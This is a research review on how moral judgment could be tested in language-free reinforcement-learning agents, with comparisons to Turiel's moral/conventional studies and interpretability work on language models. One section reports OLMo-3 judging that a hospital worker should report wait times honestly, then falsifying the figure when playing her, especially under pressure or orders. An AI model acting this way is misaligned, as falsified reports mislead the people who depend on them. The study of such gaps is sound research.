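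A crude intervention might break the network, so the experimenter should also remove random directions of the same length and check that the agent still moves and eats permitted berries normally. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues faced the same problem with rats. They injected a drug that temporarily shuts down the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that responds both to a rat's own pain and to another rat's. The 11 rats that got the drug switched levers less than the 12 that got salt water, but were just as quick to collect their food. The drug may also have made them less flexible in general, but this is uncertain because only 13 of these rats were tested for flexibility.

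### A controlled test on language models

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) made the most careful attempt so far to separate moral judgment from other judgments inside a network, studying 14 language models. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only a few words. Some pairs were moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child at the playground. Others involved norms that aren't moral, including etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party) and prudence. The rest were descriptive and involved no judgment of anyone's conduct. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the pairs rated them, and 227 pairs passed: 80 moral, 107 involving other norms and 40 descriptive.

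Each phrase appeared once followed by "is morally" and once followed only by "is." Liga and colleagues measured how much more probability the model gave to words like "good" and "acceptable" than to words like "bad" and "wrong." To test the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, they ran the worse phrase through the model with one head's output copied in from the better phrase, and recorded how much this measure changed. A head's share is its effect divided by the summed effects of all heads on the same pair.

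An earlier search had picked out ten heads in each model that seemed specific to moral norms. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for about the same share of the effect for moral norms, such as the one against cruelty to a child, as for other norms, such as the one against rudeness to a host. The pooled ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5 percent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Disabling the ten heads reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by about a fifth to a quarter, and the reduction was at least as large for other norms as for moral ones.

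The heads had looked moral because the moral phrases were compared with poorly matched controls. The first controls were about things like the weather and ended in words such as "is typically." In one small model, the average head had 2.25 times as large an effect on the moral phrases as on these controls. When Liga and colleagues compared moral phrases with other norms in the same sentence frame, the ratio fell to 1.03. Many of the "moral features" they had found by another method responded mainly to the word "morally" and became active even for a phrase about a harvest. A supposed harm detector in a berry agent might similarly respond to the color of the mark that harmful berries leave.

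They also found that the models encoded whether a matter was moral, but that this information had only a small effect on the verdict. A simple classifier given the output of the ten heads could identify which of five standards a phrase involved with 83 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for guessing. It did equally well with ten heads chosen at random. They then removed or exchanged the direction associated with moral words in eight of the models. In seven of these, the preference for the better moral phrase weakened by 2 to 11 percent, and the preference on other phrases weakened less or not at all.

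Liga and colleagues wrote 23 "twins," which describe the same lapse but change who might suffer, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. The models judged the risk to others more harshly in 11 of 28 combinations of model and wording, and less harshly in none. This comparison would also work well for agents. The berry game could pair the harmful berry with one that takes the same 6 points from the eater instead. A network that responded to both alike would be detecting losses in general rather than harm to others.

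Liga and colleagues' results don't carry over to berry agents, because the language models could have picked up the overlap between morality and etiquette from human text. They also inferred each verdict from evaluative words, which a berry agent doesn't have, and didn't measure behavior. They say their findings are neutral on whether moral judgment in people is a domain of its own.

The method can also be applied to agents that cannot give reasons. The experimenter would build pairs of scenes that are identical except that one permitted berry is replaced with a harmful berry, a forbidden but harmless berry, or a permitted berry of another color. Copying the activity of one part of the network from one scene to the other would show how much that part affects the probability of eating. No raters are necessary, because the experimenter knows who loses points in each scene.

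A ratio near 1 could easily be misread. The network must turn everything the agent takes into account into a decision to eat or not, so its last layers will probably treat harm and punishment alike, even in an agent that cares about its neighbors. The test should target earlier layers, where information about the neighbor's loss and information about likely punishment may still be separate. If removing the information about loss makes the agent eat harmful berries that go unpunished, and removing the information about punishment makes it eat harmless berries that are punished, then different information causes the agent to avoid each kind of berry.

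## What cannot be tested without language

Even an experimenter who has traced harm through an agent's network has no statement from the agent to compare with what the children in Turiel's studies said. This matters more for some criteria than for others. The table lists a verdict for each criterion, assuming that the proposed experiments work as designed.

| Criterion | What behavior captures | What it captures in part | What it misses |
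|---|---|---|---|
| Authority independence | Whether the agent avoids an act after the rule-giver permits it | Whether permission matters apart from the lower risk of punishment | Whether the authority had any right to permit the act |
| Generality | Whether the agent keeps a rule in a group that lacks it | Whether it holds its new neighbors to the rule | Judgments about people it can never meet |
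| Seriousness | Which of two matched violations it punishes harder | How much worse it finds one than the other | How bad it finds an act that it has no use for punishing |
| Justification | Whether harm to a neighbor causes the response | Which feature of the harm matters | Harm offered to someone else as a reason |

A test without language preserves authority independence better than Turiel's other criteria. Turiel's question changes one fact, whether the person in charge forbids the act, and an experimenter can change the same fact in a game. The main loss is the idea of jurisdiction. Tisak and colleagues could ask children whether a mother or a teacher had the right to decide. If an agent disregards the altar's permission to eat the harmful berry, its behavior shows only that the permission made no difference, not whether the agent thinks the altar had the right to give it.

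Generality can be only partly tested without language. Moving an agent to another place shows which rules it keeps following, and a lasting difference between matched rules is good evidence that it treats some as more general than others. But the agent can express a view about the people who live there only by punishing them, and it may have other reasons for punishing them or holding back.

The test of seriousness is the least reliable of the three because the severity of punishment depends heavily on what deters. A child can call an act very wrong without wanting anyone punished for it, but an agent that fires only when it is useful cannot express that view. This limitation matters less because Turiel's own group gave seriousness little weight.

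Experiments can test only part of the justification criterion. They can establish that harm causes an agent's response, arguably better than an interview can, but not that the agent would give harm as its reason.

### A case that never happens

A child can consider a school that has no rule against pushing without learning what happens to children who push there, but an agent without language has to enter that school, and its experience there may change it.

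Freezing the agent's weights removes most of this problem, and copying the agent helps with the rest. An experimenter can put a thousand copies of one agent into the new situation, record each copy's first choice, and then delete the copies, whereas a psychologist can observe a child's first response to a question only once.

A harder problem is that the agent responds to the world it is in, without supposing a different one. Once the altar stops forbidding a berry, the berry really is permitted. Some training methods include a second network, called a critic, that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. The experimenter could come closer to posing a hypothetical by showing a frozen critic a scene that never takes place and reading its estimate.

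The critic's number measures how good a scene is overall, not whether the act is wrong. Suppose an unpunished harmful berry gives the eater 6 points and takes 6 from a neighbor. For an agent with an other-regarding weight of 0.5, eating it is worth 6 − 3 = +3 points, so the critic rates the scene as good. A child can say both that she would love to have the swing and that pushing someone off it would be wrong, but the critic combines the temptation and the objection into one number. A designer could train separate critics for the agent's own reward and the neighbor's, but would then have decided in advance what the parts of a moral judgment are.

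### Breaking a rule one accepts

The same example shows why compliance is not a judgment. The agent eats the berry although it gives its neighbor's loss real weight, much as a person may steal and feel bad about it. Obedience can mislead too, since more than half of the participants in *Why people follow rules* obeyed a pointless rule even though doing so left them worse off. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes the relation between moral judgment and moral action as moral psychology's central empirical problem since a review by Blasi in 1980.

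Researchers can separate the two in a language model by asking it questions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks a model three questions about the same dilemma, in which an observer must decide whether to report someone. Each question has a rough counterpart in the berry game.

| Question to a language model | Closest measure for an agent without language |
|---|---|
| Is it morally acceptable? | Which violators it punishes |
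| Do people report? | How much its neighbors' actions surprise it |
| Do you report? | Its own compliance |

Sanctioning is a better substitute for judgment than compliance. An enforcer isn't tempted by a berry that its neighbor has already eaten, so its own appetite doesn't affect its response. Like most of Turiel's questions, sanctioning also concerns someone else's conduct.

Punishment is also an imperfect measure of moral judgment. A soccer referee penalizes an offside player without thinking the player did anything immoral, so a sanction may show only that a rule is in force. A failure to punish is even harder to interpret, because people put up with a lot of behavior they think is wrong to avoid the unpleasantness or risk of objecting.

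Leniency can even come from concern for the violator. In the earlier example with a 12-point beam, a selfish enforcer would punish only if the victim's loss exceeded about 1.7 points. The threshold rose to about 4.3 points for an enforcer with a weight of 0.5 and 4.6 for one with a weight of 1. An experimenter who treated every unpunished act as approved would rank these agents in the wrong order.

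Comparing two rules removes some of these distortions if punishing either violator loses the agent the same reward and has the same effect. If the agent then punishes one violator but not the other, that difference is probably as close to a judgment as behavior without language gets. The comparison still can't detect disapproval that the agent never acts on.

### A cause is not yet a reason

Smoke sets off a smoke alarm, which stops when the smoke is removed and starts again when a new kind of smoke is added. The alarm would pass simple versions of the tests for harm described earlier, but it does not offer smoke as its reason for sounding.

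A child who says "because it hurts" tells her listener what would change her mind. The listener can then argue with her, perhaps by pointing out that the other boy was only pretending to cry. An experimenter can change the facts for an agent without language, but can't argue with it about how it interprets them.

In an interview, a child can also give a reason that the researcher didn't expect. Taking 6 points from a neighbor is a harm, an unfair gain and possibly a theft. Two children might object to it equally strongly, one because the victim was hurt and the other because it wasn't fair. To separate these reasons in agents, the experimenter would have to think of each one beforehand and build a berry for it.

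Designers can give an agent explicit reasons without conversation by building them in. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes a learning agent with a "reason theory," a set of formal rules that link facts about a situation to moral obligations. In one example, the agent is obligated both to wait in front of a bridge and to rescue a drowning person, and it can't do both. Its theory doesn't yet rank the two obligations, so it picks one at random. It picks waiting, and a filter then blocks it from moving toward the drowning person. An outside "moral judge" can give feedback that leads the agent to improve its theory.

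An experimenter can read this agent's reasons directly, which is an advantage. But the corrections come from a judge who already knows which reason should take priority, so if the agent ended up ranking harm above convention, that would be evidence about the judge.

### When people can't say why

Some psychologists would say that little is lost without stated reasons, because the reasons people give are not good evidence of why they judge as they do. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) describes their best-known example. Participants heard about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most participants called this wrong and gave reasons, such as birth defects or emotional damage. The interviewer answered each reason by pointing to a detail in the story that ruled it out.

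At first, 20 percent said what the siblings did was OK. By the end 32 percent did, so about two-thirds still did not, even after the interviewer had challenged their reasons. According to Jonathan Haidt, many said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." He called this state moral dumbfounding and concluded that the judgment comes from immediate revulsion and that people add the reasons later. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, count findings like these as a challenge to the tradition of Piaget and Kohlberg, in which they include Turiel.

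In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) reply that the participants had good reasons, which the interviewer had refused to accept. In their first study, 24 students rated how believable the story was. They mostly accepted that the siblings would keep their secret, but tended not to believe that the act would be harmless. Anyone who kept bringing up harm after the interviewer had declared the act harmless would have seemed slow or rude. In a second study, participants showed all the usual signs of dumbfounding under questioning and later took back their admissions that they had no reasons.

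A third study accounted for people's beliefs about harm and their other moral standards, which left 14 people without a supporting reason. Three of them still disapproved, and only one (1.9 percent of the sample) did so in the "stubborn and puzzled" way that Haidt had described.

The dispute isn't over. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* object that the original study predicted more dumbfounding over harmless taboos than over harmful acts, and that Royzman and colleagues never tested this comparison. They also cite a successful replication by McHugh and colleagues, and later work that found dumbfounding in samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. But the Indian and Middle Eastern samples showed the most dumbfounding over the trolley problem, in which somebody dies whatever the participant chooses. This fits poorly with the idea that people run out of reasons because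 there is no harm to mention. *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis, also found that direct support for dumbfounding had long come from a single study.

Even if Haidt is right about Julie and Mark, a four-year-old who says that hitting is wrong "because it hurts" is giving a reason that fits the case, since somebody was hurt. People's failure to explain their verdict on a bizarre story doesn't show that they invent the reasons for their verdicts on ordinary cases.

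Both sides of the dispute give experimenters a reason to test agents by changing the harm rather than asking about it. If stated reasons come after the judgment, an experimenter learns more about the judgment's source by removing the harm than by listening to the explanation. If Royzman and colleagues are right, the reasons were sound, but the researchers had changed the story without changing what people believed. An experimenter can make the same mistake by making the red berry harmless without checking that the agent has noticed. Experimenters who can't collect justifications therefore lose less evidence about what causes a judgment than it first seems, but they still can't study how justifications are used in argument.

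### Asking a language model

Researchers can give language models the original task, and the models would probably do well. Liga and colleagues found that models identified whether a phrase involved morality, etiquette or another standard 81 to 92 percent of the time. But the models could have copied the distinction from human text, which very likely includes psychologists' writing about Turiel. Made-up words like Smetana's "dool" would keep a model from repeating a verdict in its training text, but that text also includes many stories in which making someone cry is wrong.

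Good justifications don't show whether a model understands the distinction. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked GPT-4 and a class of 68 philosophy students to explain why ten moral and conventional transgressions were or weren't wrong, then kept the best student answer for each. 286 American adults, who didn't know that a computer had written half of the passages, rated GPT-4's reasoning as better on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. Once told, they could identify the computer's answers more often than chance, possibly because those answers seemed too good. Outscoring people on justification doesn't show that a model reached its verdict the way a child does.

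Researchers have started to look for signs that the moral reasons language models give are only rhetoric. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models six moral dilemmas and collected more than 600 answers. Another language model assigned each answer to one of Kohlberg's six stages. The top two stages, which involve abstract principles, accounted for 86 percent of the answers, compared with roughly 20 percent for human adults. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, even though the models' choices varied widely. They nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas, but nearly always followed it in one about a doctor telling the truth.

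Kasat and colleagues use the term "moral ventriloquism" to mean that the models have picked up the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally produces it. They may well be right, but their study is weak evidence for this. When nearly every answer falls into one of two stages, the average can't vary much. Kohlberg's stages can also group together justifications that give completely different reasons, such as the victim's pain and a broken promise, which Turiel's categories would separate.

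The paper's numbers also conflict. It reports that every model was highly consistent across dilemmas, but a figure caption describes DeepSeek-V3.1's consistency as notably low. In one table, 10 percent of all answers are in Stage 4, but according to another caption, only two of the 13 models gave such answers, at about 11 percent each, which would be less than 2 percent overall.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticize tests of models' moral competence for focusing mainly on whether models' judgments match human ones. Turiel's task would also test how a model's verdict changes depending on whether an act is permitted and where it happens, but the results couldn't show where the model got the pattern.

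### Models that act against their own verdicts

Language models can both answer questions and act, so researchers can measure how far their actions depart from their answers. Reblitz-Richardson used two language models, Claude and GPT, to write 248 scenarios in which some pressure favors doing the wrong thing. In one, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait was 38 minutes, and a bonus that pays for her job depends on reporting less than 30 minutes. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently chose the honest figure when it was asked what Dana should do, but when it was told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

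| Condition | Scenarios in which OLMo-3 usually did what it had judged wrong |
|---|---|
| Pressure removed | 10 percent |
| Pressure present | 19 percent |
| Explicit order to do the wrong thing | 58 percent |

These percentages cover only scenarios in which the model misbehaved at least some of the time, so they overstate how often it would misbehave in general. The difference between the first two rows is also uncertain, because the stricter of two statistical methods gives an interval that reaches zero. A finer measure, based on the probability the model gave to each option, showed a small but clearer effect of pressure, at 5.4 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.1 to 8.6).

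Only two of the five models tested acted against their own judgments. One pair among the five was built from the same Llama 3.1 base model but given different further training, and of that pair only Meta's version showed this gap. Interview answers therefore predict conduct better for some models than for others, and nobody could tell which models from the answers alone.

Thinking about the stakes before acting moved both models with a gap back toward their own judgments. But in a separate set of scenarios, where following a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present, thinking moved OLMo-3 toward obeying the rule. It had the same effect on GPT-OSS-20B, which had shown no gap, while Llama 3.1 tended to contact the person who could give approval. The shift toward obeying the rule bears directly on authority independence, because a child who reasoned as Turiel described would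 have moved away from obeying it.

Other studies find bigger gaps, though they measure different things. Reblitz-Richardson cites one by Strakhov and Claude in which nine models reversed 47.6 percent of 351 choices when they went from discussing a dilemma to acting in it. That figure includes changes in either direction and is based on a single answer in each mode, so some of the reversals are probably noise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between knowing and doing widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents.

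The dumbfounding stories give a more ambiguous result. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports that GPT-5 consistently condemned harmless taboo acts but often helped with them when asked. It refused completely in a control case where the person's intent was openly malicious. The paper treats the help as a failure to turn moral judgment into action. Someone in Turiel's tradition might see it differently, since the model's conduct separated harmless acts from a malicious one more sharply than its verdicts did, but one control case isn't enough to decide between these readings.

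Language models could still help check the measures meant for agents without language. An experimenter could put one in the berry game, record whom it punishes and what it eats, and then give it Turiel's interview about the same berries. If its punishments matched its answers better than its eating did, that would support relying on punishment where no interview is possible. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) makes a similar comparison, in a grid world with non-moral tasks, between the information an agent represents, what it reports and what it does.

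### Signals that agents invent

Agents that have never seen human text but can develop their own signals are a third kind of subject, between silent agents and language models. One possible experiment would give each agent a few sounds that start out meaningless and carry no penalty. One agent, the speaker, sees which berry lies ahead but not whether enforcers are around. The listener sees the enforcers but can't tell the berries apart. Both receive the listener's reward, so neither gains by misleading the other.

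Selfish partners need only two sounds, one for permitted berries and one for forbidden ones. The listener avoids forbidden berries when enforcers are near and eats everything when they aren't, so it gains nothing from knowing which berries are harmful. Partners with a weight of 0.5 need three sounds. Without enforcers, the harmless forbidden berry is worth +2 points to them and the harmful one −1. If one sound covers both and the berries are equally common, eating is worth 0.5 points on average, so the listener eats both. With separate sounds, it eats only the harmless one and averages 1 point.

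Agents would therefore tend to develop a word for harm only if harm already mattered to them, which raises the earlier dilemma about built-in values again. The appearance of such a word would still be informative in populations whose concern for others came from depending on one another, since nobody would have told them to name harm.

Such signals might allow something like a hypothetical question. If the agents had learned to communicate about berries that weren't in view, the experimenter could play the sound for a harmful berry together with a sound for a withdrawn rule, and listen to the reply. But the experimenter can infer what a reply means only from how the agents use it. A sound that follows a theft, for example, could be a complaint, a threat or a warning to others.

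The agents would also need a use for reasons. Suppose bystanders punish any agent that fires its beam without an explanation they accept. Enforcers would then have an incentive to signal what the violator had done. Selfish enforcers would learn to give the accepted signal whether or not it was true, but bystanders that had seen the event could reject false explanations. If enforcers gave the signal for harm only when a neighbor had lost points, and bystanders that disagreed could get them to stop firing, the agents would be doing a little of what a child does when she says "because it hurts."

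## Whether the criteria hang together, and what each pattern of results would show

An agent can pass any one of these tests for reasons unrelated to morality. It may keep obeying after the enforcers leave because it dislikes breaking rules of any kind, or keep following a rule in a new group because every group it knew had that rule. Turiel claimed that the answers go together, so people should give all the moral answers about harmful acts and none of them about breaches of convention.

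Average pass rates can't show whether the criteria hang together. Suppose an experimenter trains 40 populations, gives each one four tests on the harm rule, and finds that 20 populations pass each test. If the same 20 pass all four, the responses occur together. If passing one test doesn't affect the chance of passing another, only two or three populations will pass all four (40/16 = 2.5), and the supposed distinction is four separate habits. Each test's pass rate is the same in both cases, so the experimenter has to give every test to copies of the same agents.

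In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues attribute three claims to Turiel's tradition. First, people's answers fall into two "nomological clusters", one moral and one conventional. Philosophers of science use this term for features that have a lawlike tendency to occur together. Second, violations involving harm, injustice or rights evoke the moral cluster, and other violations evoke the conventional one. Third, the first two claims hold in every culture and from an early age. Critics have tested these claims with harmless acts that people treat as moral and harmful acts that people treat as conventional.

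### Harmless acts that people treat as moral

Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller published the first influential challenge in 1987. They compared people living around an old Hindu temple in Bhubaneswar, India, with Christians and Jews from a middle-class neighborhood near the University of Chicago. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both groups treated kicking a sleeping dog as a moral offense. The Americans saw nothing wrong with a son having a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father's death, or with a widow eating fish two or three times a week. The Indian participants judged both to be serious transgressions and answered the follow-up questions as though the transgressions were moral.

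Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied that the two groups disagreed about facts, not about what makes an act moral. The Indian participants believed that the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation. They also believed that eating fish would stimulate the widow's sexual appetite and might lead her to offend her husband's spirit, causing great suffering. If these beliefs were true, both acts would harm someone. The reply is a good one for these two examples, but it is hard to assess without knowing whether the participants who objected were the ones who expected someone to suffer.

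In 1993, Haidt, Koller and Dias therefore asked participants directly whether anyone was hurt. Their stories included a family that eats its dog after a car kills it, and a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. They questioned people in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, wealthy Porto Alegre and poorer Recife. Participants in Recife treated more of these acts as moral transgressions than those in Philadelphia did, with Porto Alegre in between. Social class mattered much more than city, and poorer groups moralized more in all three cities. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (Kelly and Stich, 2008) reports that these groups condemned many of the acts even when they acknowledged that nobody was harmed.

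This study's weakness is its follow-up questions. Haidt and colleagues asked whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether a country where people often did such things had a bad custom. Kelly and Stich write that the participants' judgments did not depend on any authority, but neither question mentions an authority, as the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes them. Turiel's group also rejects punishment as a criterion.

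In two studies, from 2016 and 2020, Berniūnas and colleagues largely avoided these problems. They asked participants about harm and kept close to Turiel's own questions, using acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag and defecating in a Buddhist temple. Participants gave moral answers about many acts that they themselves had called harmless. This is the best evidence that the moral cluster extends beyond harm, though it comes from only two studies.

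Turiel's group had already found a similar case in 1991, when Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb asked American high school and college students about incest. Many said it would be wrong even if it were legal, and wrong in other countries too, but they appealed to biology, religion or custom instead of harm. The researchers saw that their criteria would classify these judgments as moral, and decided to reserve the word "moral" for more typical cases. That decision makes the link between harm and morality partly true by definition, so the link can't also count as a finding.

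### Disgust without a victim

Nichols's experiment about a dinner guest who spits in his water raises a different problem, because the criteria gave different results for the same act. American college students thought the spitting was wrong even if the host allowed it, but they did not extend the rule to other places. American children did extend it. Ordinary breaches of etiquette got the usual conventional answers. Nichols thus found three patterns of answers about rules that did not appear to involve harm, while Turiel's account predicts only one.

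Royzman, Leeman and Baron replied that most people think the other guests are affected, as their 71 percent figure showed. They also repeated the part of the experiment that linked the answers to disgust, but gave participants the disgust questionnaire two weeks before the story. This time only participants' ratings of harm, not their sensitivity to disgust, predicted whether they would still condemn the spitting if no norm forbade it or if it happened in a country that accepted it.

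To test whether strong feelings make people apply a rule everywhere, Kelly and colleagues asked participants about funerals at which mourners eat part of a dead relative. They found that 74 percent said this was OK in foreign cultures and 56 percent in Northern California. If the idea disgusted participants, as seems likely, disgust did not lead most of them to apply a rule against it everywhere.

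The criteria could also give conflicting results if a subject fails to reason about hypothetical cases. In 2014, Royzman, Landy and Goodwin tested whether people think past their first intuition. People who scored lower were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to work would be wrong even in a culture that had agreed to allow it. The researchers suggested that this might explain the class differences that Haidt found. That explanation is uncertain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, because they didn't compare richer and poorer participants directly. But agents could also fail to reason about hypothetical cases, which is why the altar test needs its practice berries.

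### Harms that an authority approves

Until 2007, critics had focused on harmless acts. Kelly and colleagues noticed that researchers had tested only harms a child might commit at school, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They recruited 1,635 adults online and showed each one a short scenario, then the same scenario with one fact changed. In one scenario, a teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children. In another, a sergeant threatens and physically abuses trainee commandos during simulated interrogations. The table shows how many participants said the act was OK.

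| Harm | Authority prohibits it | Authority does not prohibit it |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 9 percent | 58 percent |
| Hitting at school | 14 percent | 52 percent |
| Spanking a pupil | 5 percent | 44 percent |
| Whipping a sailor | 6 percent | 22 percent |
| Abusing a prisoner | 1 percent | 15 percent |
| Pulling hair at school | 4 percent | 14 percent |

Permission made every one of these harms more acceptable. Distance in time had a similar effect on judgments about whipping a drunken sailor. When the whipping took place on a ship 300 years ago, 51 percent of respondents accepted it, compared with 10 percent when it took place on a ship in 2004. The effect for slavery was small, with 11 percent accepting it in ancient Greece and Rome and 7 percent in the American South.

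These numbers cast doubt on the claim that harm always evokes the moral answers, though for four of the six harms, most participants still rejected the act when the authority didn't prohibit it. The numbers are weaker evidence on whether the answers cluster, because each participant saw only one scenario, which varied either the authority or the time and place. Someone who thinks spanking is fine with the principal's permission might also think its acceptability depends on the country, in which case spanking would belong to the conventional cluster.

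One of two replies in Rosas (2012), *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, is that punishment is a special case. In four of the nine sets of scenarios, the victim was also an offender, such as the drunken sailor or the boy who hit other children. People may think an authority can decide when to punish someone without thinking it can permit harm to the innocent. Reichlin (2024), in *The Domain of Morality*, defends the harm rule in a similar way against the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who argued that a prohibition with so many accepted exceptions is empty. Reichlin answers that all societies forbid gratuitous harm, and that harming a member of one's own group always requires a special reason.

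This explains the spanking and whipping results well, but not why half the participants accepted hitting at school, where the victim had done nothing. Rosas's second reply is that permission brings two rules into conflict, so a participant who says that hitting is "OK" may mean only that it doesn't break the school's rule. Rosas contrasts this with interviews by Nucci, who asked whether it would be wrong for religious authorities to remove a rule. More than 90 percent of Catholic youths said it would be wrong to remove the rules against stealing or hurting others, but only 40 percent said so about rules on religious or sexual behavior. About 90 percent of Orthodox Jews and Christian fundamentalists said it would be wrong even for God to change moral rules.

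Nucci's question is clearer, but this second reply also undermines the evidence for Turiel's view. Turiel's standard question also describes a teacher who says there is no rule against the act. If permission makes "OK" ambiguous, it was just as ambiguous for the children whose answers supported Turiel, so his defenders can't discount the adults' answers and keep the children's.

### The same question in seven societies

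In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and Kanovsky (2015) used seven harms that are much harder to justify, such as rape and unprovoked wife-beating. Their participants came from seven societies, five of them small-scale. Each participant rated an act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good," then rated it again supposing that a local authority approved, that it happened long ago, or that it happened far away.

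The researchers expected condemnation to weaken in all three cases. Their view, which they call moral parochialism, is that people condemn wrongdoing mainly to manage their standing among those around them, so they have less to gain from condemning a distant act or one a local leader accepts. Condemnation did weaken in every society.

Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, reanalyzed the same answers by counting how many responses that began as "bad" or "extremely bad" stayed in those two categories, and how many did not soften at all. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the seven societies.

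| What changed | Still bad or extremely bad | No softening at all |
|---|---|---|
| A local authority approved | 86–98 percent | 69–83 percent |
| It happened long ago | 77–97 percent | 56–81 percent |
| It happened far away | 83–98 percent | 57–82 percent |

In their reply, *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016), Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues point out that they never predicted that people would come to approve of rape. They predicted that when judgments changed, they would mostly soften, and that is what happened. On average, participants who softened their judgment outnumbered those who hardened it by more than four to one when an authority approved of the act, more than nine to one when it happened long ago, and more than eleven to one when it happened far away. When they reduced the scale to wrong or not wrong, the effect remained in six of the seven societies.

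Both sides counted correctly. Permission and distance weaken condemnation, but most people still think these acts are wrong. The second fact matters more to whether the criteria occur together, and it favors a cluster with exceptions over no cluster. Piazza and Sousa also defend a narrower claim than Turiel's, that people treat harm as wrong everywhere and regardless of authority when they see it as unjust or as a violation of basic rights.

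Experimenters should therefore record both whether an agent still objects after the change and how much its objection weakens. Fessler and colleagues expect people to be more parochial when judging requires a sacrifice, such as spending resources to punish wrongdoers abroad. Agents that lose points whenever they fire a beam are always in that position.

### Is moral judgment a natural kind?

Chemists found out what gold is by starting with clear samples and looking for properties that these samples shared and other substances lacked, not by studying how people use the word. The philosopher Victor Kumar, developing a suggestion by Kelly and colleagues, defends Turiel's task in the same way. He argues that moral judgment is a natural kind, a category that exists in human psychology whatever we call it. Psychologists started with clear examples of moral judgments and discovered that people treat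 most of them as independent of authority and general. If that is right, it doesn't matter that Turiel took his criteria from an unsettled philosophical debate, because the evidence has since shown that they go together.

Kumar doesn't require the cluster to be free of exceptions, which makes the defense more plausible but also harder to refute. Stich objects that the adult harms show large departures from the pattern, not just a few exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that researchers have never used the task to test most of the serious offenses found around the world, including blasphemy, marrying a cousin and failing to circumcise a son. It says whether the natural-kind defense succeeds is an open question, which seems fair. A 2002 conference paper by Fitton and Dowker also raises doubt, because children no longer distinguished moral from conventional violations when the two were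 matched for seriousness. Tisak and Turiel's work on seriousness would suggest the opposite.

If there is no moral kind, something else must explain why people feel bound by some rules and not others. In 2006, Chandra Sripada and Stich proposed that humans have a single innate capacity for all types of norms. One part of it identifies the rules that the surrounding group enforces and infers their content. Another part stores those rules and motivates people to obey them and punish violators, whatever the personal consequences.

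Kelly and Stich compare this with a model that has separate stores for moral and conventional rules, under which the answers should cluster. With a single store, a person should treat any rule in it as independent of authority, because the motive to follow it doesn't come from authority. But the rule may apply to everybody or only to unmarried men, and a violation may be grave or trivial, so authority independence need not go with generality, seriousness or harm.

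They conclude that the mixed evidence favors the single store. The evidence fits that model but supports it only weakly, because a model that lets the answers occur "in just about any combination" would fit almost any pattern. The model also doesn't explain why so many studies of hitting and pajamas found the answers together.

### Adding the hard cases to the berry game

The human pattern is therefore a contested benchmark, and an agent shouldn't have to follow it more strictly than people do. Testing only one plainly harmful berry and one plainly harmless one would also repeat the limitation of the schoolyard studies. The test set should include harms that an authority approves and taboos that protect nobody. These additions are also proposals, and their numbers are illustrative.

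The altar could permit agents to take 6 points from a neighbor that has done nothing, and separately from a neighbor that has just robbed someone else. An agent that gains 2 points from either act and has an other-regarding weight of 0.5 values each at 2 − 3 = −1 and refuses both, which makes it more consistent than the people in the online study. If its weight dropped to 0.2 for robbers, it would value harming them at 2 − 1.2 = +0.8 and would harm only robbers, as Rosas thinks many people would.

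Permission can also change what an agent believes about the harm. Piazza and Sousa suggest that some people who changed their minds may have assumed that the authority knew something they didn't. Suppose that some harms the altar permits are a kind of training, in which a neighbor loses 6 points now but gains 8 later. If an agent with a weight of 0.5 gives this a probability b, the act is worth

2 + 0.5 × [2b − 6(1 − b)] = 4b − 1,

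so the agent goes ahead once b exceeds one quarter. It would look obedient although it cares about its neighbor and is only using the altar as evidence. To prevent this, the altar's permission must carry no information about what happens to the neighbor.

The disagreement about Bhubaneswar suggests a test of mistaken beliefs. In half the populations, a storm would take 6 points from a neighbor soon after anyone ate a yellow berry, while in the other half the same storms would come at random. Yellow berries would be harmless in both, but agents in the first half would have reason to believe that eating them causes storms. An agent with a weight of 0.5 that assigns this harm probability b values the berry at 2 − 3b and avoids it once b exceeds two thirds. If the two halves then treat yellow berries differently, they disagree about the facts rather than about which kinds of rules matter.

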